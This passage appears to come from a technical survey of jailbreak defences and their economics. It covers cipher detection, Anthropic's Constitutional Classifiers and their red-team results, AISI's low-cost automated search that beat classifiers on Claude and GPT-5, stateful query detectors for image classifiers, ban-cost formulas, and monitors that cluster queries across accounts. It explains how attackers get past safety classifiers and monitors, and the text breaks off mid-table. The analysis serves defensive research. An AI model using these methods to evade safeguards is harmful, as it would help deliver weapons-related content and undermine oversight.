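Some prompts hide a request in a cipher or another encoding, which the target may be able to read even when a safety classifier cannot. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects such text from the number of characters per token, without running a language model. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has long tokens for common words but breaks unfamiliar strings into short pieces. GPT-4o's tokenizer split a 613-character passage of English into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher replaced every letter, the same passage took 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92 characters per token.

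The test set contained about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. The method's accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9% with the tokenizers of four recent model families. But only one prompt in six was ordinary, so 99.8% accuracy could still mean a false positive rate of about 1% if most errors were on ordinary prompts. Perplexity scores from small versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from the ordinary ones.

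The method also had trouble with Chinese and Arabic, where tokens contain few characters even in normal writing. Zychlinski and Kainan added GPT-2's older tokenizer to recognise these scripts, because it often splits one of their characters into several tokens. They did not test encoded text in these languages.

Filters can also handle many languages by comparing meanings. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a filter that compares each prompt with a fixed collection of English examples. It uses a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar numerical representations, even when they are in different languages. On test sets of mostly well-known jailbreak templates, the filter caught 78% to 92% of jailbreaks while flagging at most 1% of harmless prompts. A larger collection caught more jailbreaks but also flagged more harmless prompts.

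A detector can also avoid many false positives on code by examining the target model's internal activity. HERALD, from *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), tracks how a model's representation of a prompt changes from layer to layer. On four open models, it flagged none of the harmless prompts in a coding test and a mathematics test, though such text often has high perplexity. Its average false positive rate over seven tests was below 1.5%, but on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the rate was between 2.9% and 6.1%. A company whose customers mostly send everyday requests could therefore see a false positive rate several times the average.

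A filter that takes little compute can still be useful for deciding which prompts need a more intensive check, as Jain and colleagues proposed. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) examines this arrangement for services that receive many prompts, most of them harmless. Its detector looks for sudden changes in a language model's uncertainty about the next token, and the safety classifier Llama Guard then checks the flagged prompts. If a first filter flags 9% of harmless prompts and sends only flagged prompts to the classifier, the company avoids about 91% of the cost of classifying harmless traffic, and a customer whose harmless prompt is flagged may notice only a short delay. But the classifier would never check a fluent jailbreak that the first filter had failed to flag.

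## Constitutional Classifiers: expert hours against automated queries

Stopping a jailbreak written in ordinary prose requires a filter that judges the meaning of the prompt and the answer. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers for this purpose, mainly to keep Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Hundreds of people have tried to break them by hand, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has broken them with an automated search. These efforts allow an unusually direct comparison between expert hours and large numbers of automated queries.

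### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules about which kinds of content are permitted and which are forbidden. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic turns these rules into training data. A language model without safety training writes questions about every kind of content, along with harmful and harmless answers. Programs then translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add attacks generated by another model and harmless text from contractors, then train language models to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without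 waiting for real attacks.

The original system had two classifiers. The input classifier read the prompt. After each token the model wrote, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer of protection added, using prompts sampled from people who had tried to jailbreak the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many prompts had changed the question so much that even the model with no safety training did not give a harmful answer.

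### What the defence costs its owner

The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The researchers then added many more harmless categories to the rules, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. This second version reduced the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. That increase is about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions.

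Attackers later found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers combined, so they put a check that uses much less computation in front of it.

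That check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations that the protected model has already produced while writing. In the paper's example, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model family, needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token (2 × 46 layers × 4,096 activations). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

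The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or 500 in a million. About 55,000 in a million would get the second check. Unlike a perplexity filter, the probe can also catch harmful requests in fluent prose.

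Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions of the defence. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused |
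|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% as much computation as running Claude Opus 4. Its claim of 87% fewer refusals is weaker, because it compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% rate from 2025. In the table, the older design's refusal rate was 0.073%, so the final system refuses about a third less often than that design, and slightly more often than the two versions in between.

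The gain in security is also uncertain, because the final system's rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the older design's rate, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. If vulnerabilities occurred independently, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in their target questions, rewards and protected models.

The average refusal rate can be low even when the rate for some customers is high. Anthropic acknowledged when writing about Claude Fable 5 that beneficial and harmful uses of AI in biology are often hard to tell apart. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that, after developers complained, an update would cut interventions on medical or biology questions by 85%. If the update lets no additional harmful requests through, at least 85% of the earlier interventions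 on these questions were unnecessary.

### Two tests with human attackers

Anthropic tested the original design twice, first in a private programme for invited participants and then in a public challenge, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Later accounts sometimes mix up the figures from the two tests.

| | Private test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
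| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Target questions | 10 | 8 |
| Rewards offered | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 and $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Participants who answered every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |

The private test used the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so its results are weak evidence about a system that customers would accept. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's. Many of the partial successes exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The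 4,720 hours are an estimate from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic usually describes the total as more than 3,000 hours.

The public test is better evidence of what skilled people can do. Participants held more than 300,000 chats with a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for the first five days nobody got it to answer all eight questions about chemical weapons. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, succeeded in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. Another came close but had to supply parts of an answer and change the prompt considerably for some questions. The other two got detailed answers, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal one.

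The 3,700 hours are the total for all 339 entrants, so the winners spent less than that. The average entrant spent about 11 hours and held almost 900 chats. At $40 an hour, the total would be worth $148,000, but a single attacker with the winners' skill would pay far less. An attacker with a typical entrant's skill might pay for a week's work and get nothing, since only one of the 339 entrants found a clearly universal jailbreak.

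Two features of the public test made the attackers' work easier than it would be in practice. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who repeatedly triggered them. But the test lasted only a week, and a longer one would probably have produced more full successes, since all four came in the last two days.

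Later tests recorded how long individual discoveries took. On the older design with separate classifiers, testers found four universal jailbreaks, which they reported took an average of 27 hours each. On the exchange classifier, they found one after 100 hours. In 1,736 hours of testing the final system, they found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

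AISI's experts have also found that some safeguards now take much longer to break. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack they already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. He attributed most of this kind of progress to companies' investment in specific safeguards, including classifiers, rather than to more capable models. On one model, the team needed about five hours to unlock biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to unlock other kinds of harm. The team had still broken every model it tested.

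### A search that cost $330

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) reported an automated search that succeeded with a very large number of queries. They ran it in November 2025 against the Constitutional Classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, and against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. Both runs produced universal jailbreaks for questions about biological misuse. The scores below show how many of the expected technical details appeared in answers to questions that the search had not used.

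| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Cost per query | $0.0005 | $0.00026 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 attempts | 39.9% | 94.3% |

Basic prompting to draw out fuller answers raised the average score against the Constitutional Classifiers to 68%, and the best score in 50 attempts to 80.4%. According to Davies and colleagues, Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its reward programme.

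The search sent 660,000 queries, more than twice as many as all 339 people in the public test. At their pace of about 81 chats an hour, that many queries would take about 8,100 hours. The queries cost $330, which would pay for only about eight hours of work at $40 an hour.

The low price per query keeps the total cost down. At one cent each, the same 660,000 queries would cost $6,600. A higher price would deter some attackers, but a company cannot easily charge attackers twenty times as much without also charging its customers more.

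Sending many queries was not enough by itself. Davies and colleagues also tried random variation, in the style of Best-of-N, against a much simpler classifier they had built from a small OpenAI model. Random variation did not succeed within the experiment, whereas their own search needed about 25,000 to 30,000 queries. Their attack is therefore close to brute force in its number of target calls, but designing it took the kind of expertise associated with precision attacks.

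### What the $330 leaves out

Development is probably the largest missing cost. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* mentions months of research and says that a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. If development took 500 hours at $100 an hour, it would have cost $50,000, about 150 times the query bill. The hours and hourly rate are invented, but at any realistic salary, development would have cost far more than the queries.

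However, development only has to happen once. AISI used the same approach against two companies' systems, and anyone who obtained a working program would pay mainly for the queries. AISI therefore withheld some details of the algorithm and did not release its code or the text that worked.

The search also targeted only the classifiers. To overcome the refusals of Claude and GPT-5 themselves, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that a person had found. They describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, so finding one probably adds little work for an expert, but a beginner would have to find or copy one.

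The accounts used in the GPT-5 work were exempt from bans, according to a note in the paper. The search triggered many flags, and repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. Even if a classifier flagged only one query in a hundred, 660,000 queries would produce 6,600 flags. An ordinary attacker would have to keep replacing accounts, which could easily cost more than the queries.

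AISI notes that the Constitutional Classifiers are designed to resist less skilled attackers, who may have smaller query budgets and would struggle to implement such a search. This is a reasonable aim, and other evidence suggests that Anthropic is achieving it. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI attacked four models in July 2026 with a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an estimated cost of $58. It found none for Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The $330 search used a different method on an older model, so comparing the two prices doesn't measure a change in security, though it does show how strongly the work factor depends on the attacker's tools. The defence against unskilled attackers would become much weaker if someone published a program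 as effective as AISI's.

### Flags as a warning

Davies and colleagues conclude that developers should add batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. They think better classifiers could make the attack slower and more complicated but probably could not prevent it if the classifiers still evaluate each exchange separately. A monitor that groups similar queries can stop the unmodified search, whose low price depends on sending hundreds of thousands of queries without interruption.

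After the public test, Anthropic wrote that in normal use it could watch for people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. These measures would also hinder human experts, but experts send far fewer queries. A tester who needs 30 hours at 81 chats an hour sends about 2,400 queries, less than half a percent of what the automated search sent. An expert attacker may therefore be harder to notice, even though each jailbreak costs more in labour.

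AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it. Both companies reproduced it with AISI's help and developed specific measures against it. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human-written jailbreaks.

Anthropic researchers later also ran the search against the classifiers the company was using at the time (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). Between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts got past the classifier, depending on which of three Claude models it was protecting. The classifier scored each exchange alone, so the result supports AISI's argument about single exchanges but does not measure how well monitoring across queries would work.

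### How useful the answers are

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still produce a poor answer, because the model has to deal with the jailbreak as well as the question. This loss of quality, often called the jailbreak tax, reduces what the attacker gets for each successful query. Zhu and colleagues measure it as

relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

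If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% under a jailbreak, the relative loss is 25%.

Some jailbreaks make a model nearly useless. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would give 25%. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues review found accuracy losses of over 90% for some attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR and TAP. High success rates for such attacks can therefore greatly overstate how much useful help they provide.

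Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The average performance loss was 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% on Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to cause larger losses. More capable models were better at decoding disguised requests, which explains part of the difference between models.

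The attacker needs a jailbreak that passes the classifier and leaves the model able to answer well. AISI's automated search was the only one of the 28 that did both on all three protected models.

| Jailbreak | Share of harmful prompts that passed the classifier | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's automated search | 92% to 100% | Under 5% |
| Closest rival | 84% on two of the three models | 10% to 14% |
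| Complex ciphers | 52% to 92% | About a third |
| Most others | Near zero | Varied widely |

On Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the automated search reduced the model's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues also found that the versions best at passing the classifier did no more damage to the answers than the others. A defender therefore can't count on a stronger classifier to force attackers into jailbreaks that spoil the answers.

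Small differences in quality matter more when a task has many steps. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers, and the model normally gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is 35%. If the accuracy of each answer falls by a relative 2%, to about 88%, that chance drops to about 28%. If accuracy falls by a third, to 60%, the chance drops to 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model of a long project to argue that their classifiers could greatly reduce the help a non-expert gets, even if some answers slip through. Non-experts also have trouble telling which answers are wrong, so they can't just repeat the failed steps.

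Averaged over all the models, the loss was larger on questions that require reasoning (21.8% on GPQA Diamond) than on a set that mostly tests recall (12.0%). In a preliminary test on an agentic biology task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average. This suggests that jailbreaks may still make a model less useful to attackers who want it to carry out long tasks.

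Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. The advice is sound for the strongest attacks. An attacker can choose the jailbreak with the smallest loss, so that jailbreak's 2% loss matters more than the average across all 28. However, the measurements come from one company's models and use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

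## Detecting repeated queries to image classifiers, and the cost of banned accounts

Researchers first developed stateful detection for image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" or "nudity" to a picture. They wanted to stop people from making adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person hardly notices but the classifier mislabels them. The work matters for jailbreaks because it produced the first good measurements of what happens when a defender compares queries, and of how many accounts an attacker would lose.

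### Why the attacks send near-identical images

An attacker with white-box access can calculate which pixel changes would push the classifier towards the wrong label, while one with black-box access has to work them out from the results of many queries.

One common attack, NES (natural evolution strategies), sends the classifier many copies of an image, each with slightly different random noise, and uses the answers to estimate which change would most help fool it. It then makes a small change in that direction and repeats the process. The Boundary Attack starts with a picture that already gets the label the attacker wants, such as "cat", and moves it in small steps towards a picture of a dog, checking after each step that the classifier still answers "cat".

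These methods only work if the steps are small, so the queries must be similar. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) examined eight such attacks and found that consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer to each other than ordinary images. Customers rarely send thousands of nearly identical pictures, so this pattern is a strong sign of an attack even when each picture looks harmless.

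### Comparing each query with an account's earlier ones

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that looks for this pattern. The closest earlier system they knew of, PRADA, used query histories to catch people trying to copy a model.

The detector uses a neural network to convert each image into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar lists. For every new query, it finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the company closes the account. The attacker then has to open another, so the number of detections equals the number of accounts lost.

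Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs. The table gives averages for one adversarial example.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, best version adapted to the detector | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
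| Attack using a copy trained by the attacker | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The detector cannot flag an attack before the 51st query, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. It therefore caught the two unmodified attacks almost as early as it could. Both still succeeded every time, but the defence made them more expensive. Google then charged $1.50 per thousand image queries, so the Boundary Attack's queries would have cost about $22. If a new account cost $5, the 288 accounts would have added $1,440.

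The attack in the last row ran partly on the attacker's own computer and triggered the fewest detections per run. But if its failed runs triggered as many detections as its successful ones, it used about 586 accounts per success, twice as many as the Boundary Attack. Its goal was also easier, since it only had to produce the next most likely wrong label.

The detector has no series of queries to compare when an attack is prepared entirely offline. Chen and colleagues suggested combining the detector with a classifier trained to resist such attacks. In their test, this training reduced the error rate under one transferred attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

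They also considered an attacker who wanted to keep a single account and somehow knew which queries would trigger a detection. They estimated that, depending on how the company stored the query history, one adversarial example would either take this attacker more than a year or cost about $1,500 in queries, compared with about $20 without the detector.

The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger a detection if someone sent them in random order. They acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate.

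### Blacklight: comparing queries from all users

Li and colleagues argued that closing accounts only delays a determined attacker, because new accounts are cheap. In one example, an attacker who opened a new account after every ban completed the attack with only 6 of 328 queries rejected. By 2022, the most efficient attack they tested on CIFAR-10 needed about 1,000 queries, or about 20 accounts at 51 queries each. At $5 per account, the attack would cost $100, which would deter a prankster but not someone who expects to earn thousands of dollars.

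Blacklight therefore compares each query with those of all users. Chen and colleagues' detector was too slow for this. With a million earlier queries in one store, it took about 12 seconds per image, while the classifier itself took 0.05 seconds. Blacklight saves time by reducing each image to a compact fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. It divides the image into short, overlapping strips. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 strips of 20 values each.
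3. It converts each strip into a hash, a number that is the same for identical strips but reveals nothing about their content.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

If a new image shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any earlier image, Blacklight rejects the query. Nearly identical images share most of their strips, so they also share most of their hashes. Blacklight can look up matching hashes without going through the earlier images one by one.

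Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against the eight attacks on four image collections. These are some of the results for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs:

| Attack | Success rate without Blacklight | Queries needed without Blacklight | Queries before first detection | Share of attack queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores visible | 99% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% |
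| Boundary Attack | 74% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% |

Blacklight detected every run of all eight attacks. When it rejected the detected queries, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries, and opening more accounts didn't help. Its record of past queries needs to be cleared regularly, perhaps once a day, but the researchers calculated that the fastest attack able to exploit the clearing would take about three years.

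The defence also needed few computing resources. A million fingerprints took up 2 gigabytes, and the check added 4 to 8 milliseconds to the 50 that the CIFAR-10 classifier took.

The false positive rate depended on what customers sent. It was below 0.1% on the four test collections, averaged 0.37% on Flickr photographs of the same kinds of object, and reached 1.74% on frames from videos. At 1.74%, a customer who sends 1,000 frames would have about 17 of them rejected, which may be tolerable. If the service closed the account at the first detection, the customer would lose it after about 57 frames on average. Rejecting queries is therefore a better response than banning when harmless queries can also resemble one another.

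A stricter threshold catches more attacks but rejects more harmless images. When Li and colleagues reduced the number of matching hashes needed for a detection from 25 to 15, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose from zero to 0.74%. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate of a broad class of such detectors and related these limits to the false positive rate.

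Li and colleagues warned that Blacklight would fail against an attack that didn't need similar queries. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues soon defeated four detectors of this kind, including Blacklight, using adaptive attacks with success rates of almost 100% (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023). *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a newer detector. The 2023 attack succeeded against it only by adding so much noise that the images lost most of their value to an attacker.

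Blacklight also worked on a program that classifies film reviews, where it detected three attacks after two queries each, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. But those attacks changed only a few words at a time. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that someone seeking a jailbreak can reword a whole request, so a detector for language models has to compare meanings.

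### Why flagged queries cost more

Even without comparing queries, a company can count how often its classifier flags each account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this makes the total number of queries a poor measure of an attack's cost. A social network lets people upload thousands of ordinary photographs, but it may suspend someone after a few prohibited ones. They propose counting the two kinds of cost separately:

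cost = total queries × price per query + flagged queries × price per flag

By this measure, existing attacks were expensive. In a test on ImageNet, a query counted as flagged if the classifier still gave the label that the attacker wanted to avoid. At least half of each attack's queries were flagged, including 84% of the Boundary Attack's.

The researchers then redesigned several attacks to cause fewer flags, usually by sending more queries in total. They tried both versions of one attack, RayS, on a commercial detector of nude and sexual images. Meta's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations, so Debenedetti and colleagues assumed an attacker would need a new account after every seven flags.

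| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| RayS, redesigned | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The redesigned attack sends 86 more queries than the original, but it triggers 93 fewer flags and needs about half as many accounts. It is therefore cheaper whenever a flag costs at least as much as an ordinary query. The account numbers are less certain, because a patient attacker could wait out a one-day restriction, unlike a permanent ban.

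Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Meta's and Twitter's rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. At the low end of that range, avoiding flags can cost more than it saves. Their redesigned version of HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by about a third but needed roughly 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. By their figures, it saves money only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one.

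They recommend reporting total and flagged queries for every attack, so that readers can apply their own prices. Jailbreak studies would benefit from reporting both counts too. If accounts were banned after seven flags, the roughly 638 blocked calls in the ReCode run against Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have used up about 91 accounts.

### The expected cost of a first success

To add the cost of bans to the earlier calculation for repeated tries, let c be the price of a query, p the chance that it succeeds, d the chance that a failed query gets the account banned, and a the price of a new account.

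The attacker needs 1/p queries on average, which cost c/p. This is the budget per success that *TRACE* measures. All but the last of these queries fail, so the average number of failures is 1/p − 1, or (1 − p)/p. Each failure leads to a ban with probability d, and each ban costs a. The total is

expected cost = c/p + a × d × (1 − p)/p

This illustration uses c = $0.0005, a = $5 and d = 0.01. The query price matches what AISI paid in its search against Anthropic's classifiers, and the other two values are invented.

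| | Brute force (p = 0.001) | Precision (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of queries | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| Cost of queries | $0.50 | $0.002 |
| Average number of bans | 10 | 0.02 |
| Cost of new accounts | $49.95 | $0.117 |
| Total | $50.45 | $0.12 |

Bans make up about 99% of the total cost for both attackers, but they cost the brute-force attacker much more in dollars. Precision saves about 50 cents per success without bans and about $50 with them. At $40 an hour, those savings would pay for 45 seconds and 75 minutes of an expert's time, respectively. A modest risk of being banned can therefore make preparation worthwhile for a single request.

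A failed query effectively costs c + a × d, which is 5.05 cents here, about 100 times the listed price. Bans cost the attacker more than queries do once a × d exceeds c, which at these prices takes only slightly more than one ban per 10,000 failed queries. Bans can thus raise an attacker's costs without a price increase for everyone, although customers still lose money to false positives. If a company wrongly banned accounts after 0.1% of harmless queries, customers would lose an average of half a cent per query, ten times the query's price, even if each ban cost them only the $5 account.

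The brute-force total depends heavily on the account price. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked what sellers charged to verify a fake account by text message in the year to July 2025. The average was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. At the US average (a = $0.26), the brute-force total falls from $50.45 to about $3.10. An account with a paid AI service may cost more, because it can also require a payment card and a subscription.

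Buying in bulk can lower the price further when accounts share resources such as phone numbers. In a worked example from *Identity Amortization* (2026), 60 accounts cost about $5.38 in total when they shared resources, compared with $8.74 when each had its own. A limit of three accounts per phone number removed the whole saving without raising the cost for an honest user with one account.

### Where the formula is too simple

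Like the earlier formula for repeated tries, this one assumes that every query has the same, independent chance of success. But variations of a prompt are often so alike that if one fails, the next probably will too. *AI Security Leaderboard* corrects its dollar estimates for such near-duplicates. If 1,000 variations are only as diverse as 250 independent ones, the correction quadruples the expected cost of the search.

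Differences between requests cause a larger error. Suppose again that half the requests have p = 0.1 and the other half p = 0.0001. Putting the average p of about 0.05 into the formula gives a cost of about $0.96 per success. The true averages are about $0.46 for an easy request and $505 for a hard one, so an attacker who keeps trying until every request succeeds pays an average of about $253 per request.

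The chance of a ban is also unlikely to stay constant. If 1% of failed queries caused a flag and the company banned an account only after seven flags, the brute-force attacker would lose about one account per success instead of ten, and the total cost would fall to about $6.

A detector like the one from 2019 cannot act on an account's first 50 queries but reacts almost at once after that. If it recognised the brute-force attacker's variations as similar and banned the account at every 51st query, that attacker would lose about 19 accounts per success, at a total cost of about $96. The precision attacker would almost always succeed within the first 50 queries and pay a fraction of a cent, for the queries alone. Detection based on repetition thus widens the cost gap between the two approaches far more than a constant risk per query does.

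The formula also leaves out bans that follow a success, which can happen when a company reviews conversations afterwards. If every success led to a ban, the brute-force total would rise only from about $50 to $55, but the precision total would rise from 12 cents to about $5.12. For a company worried about precision attacks, reviewing past conversations may therefore be more useful than counting failed attempts.

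Finally, the formula assumes that the company can't link a new account to earlier ones. If the company can link ten accounts to the same person and closes them all together, each ban costs $50 instead of $5. The brute-force total rises to about $500 and the precision total to about $1.17. A system that compares queries across all accounts, as Blacklight does, can detect a continuing attack even without identifying their owners.

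## Monitors that group similar queries across accounts

Blacklight treats any close match between queries as a sign of an attack. That would not work for a language model, because harmless customers also send many similar requests, such as the same homework question or error message. A monitor has to group queries by meaning and then assess whether each group as a whole is harmful.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such a monitor to catch attackers who divide a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and spread them over many accounts, so that no single conversation reveals the aim. Sabolić and colleagues then tested a version of the monitor against iterative jailbreak attacks. These are easier to spot in one respect, because they repeat the same harmful request.

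### From single requests to clusters

Brown and colleagues' monitor handles each new request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor, which sees only the current conversation, gives the request a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The program compares this vector with the centre of every existing cluster, which is roughly the average of the vectors already in it. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
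4. If the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a second language model reads its most suspicious conversations together with the new request and decides whether to allow or refuse the request.

To measure how close two vectors are, the program multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a request has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and two clusters have centres (1, 0) and (0, 1). The request's similarities to these centres are 0.6 and 0.8. If a request needs a similarity of at least 0.7 to join a cluster, this one joins the second, whose centre then moves slightly towards it. If the minimum were 0.9, the request would start a new cluster.

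The fourth step combines several weak signals. The program takes the k highest suspiciousness scores in the cluster and calls the second model if each is above a minimum and their sum passes a threshold. For example, with k = 3, a minimum of 0.3 and a threshold of 1.2, scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 would trigger a review, although a standard monitor that refuses only requests scoring above 0.8 would allow all three. (These numbers are invented. Brown and colleagues tuned theirs on separate data.) The program also calls the second model if a request's own score is high but not high enough for refusal.

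The second model's instructions give much more weight to matching evidence from different sessions than to repetition within one session. An early version of the monitor kept ambiguous examples in its memory for too long and produced many false positives. The final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries.

### Why comparing with cluster centres is affordable

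The monitor has to finish before the customer gets an answer, so it can't search the whole history of a busy service for every request. Comparing the request with cluster centres avoids most of that work. Let N be the number of earlier conversations, M the number of clusters and d the length of each vector. The last column uses invented sizes of N = 1,000,000, M = 5,000 and d = 1,000.

| Method | Multiplications per request | Example |
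|---|---|---|
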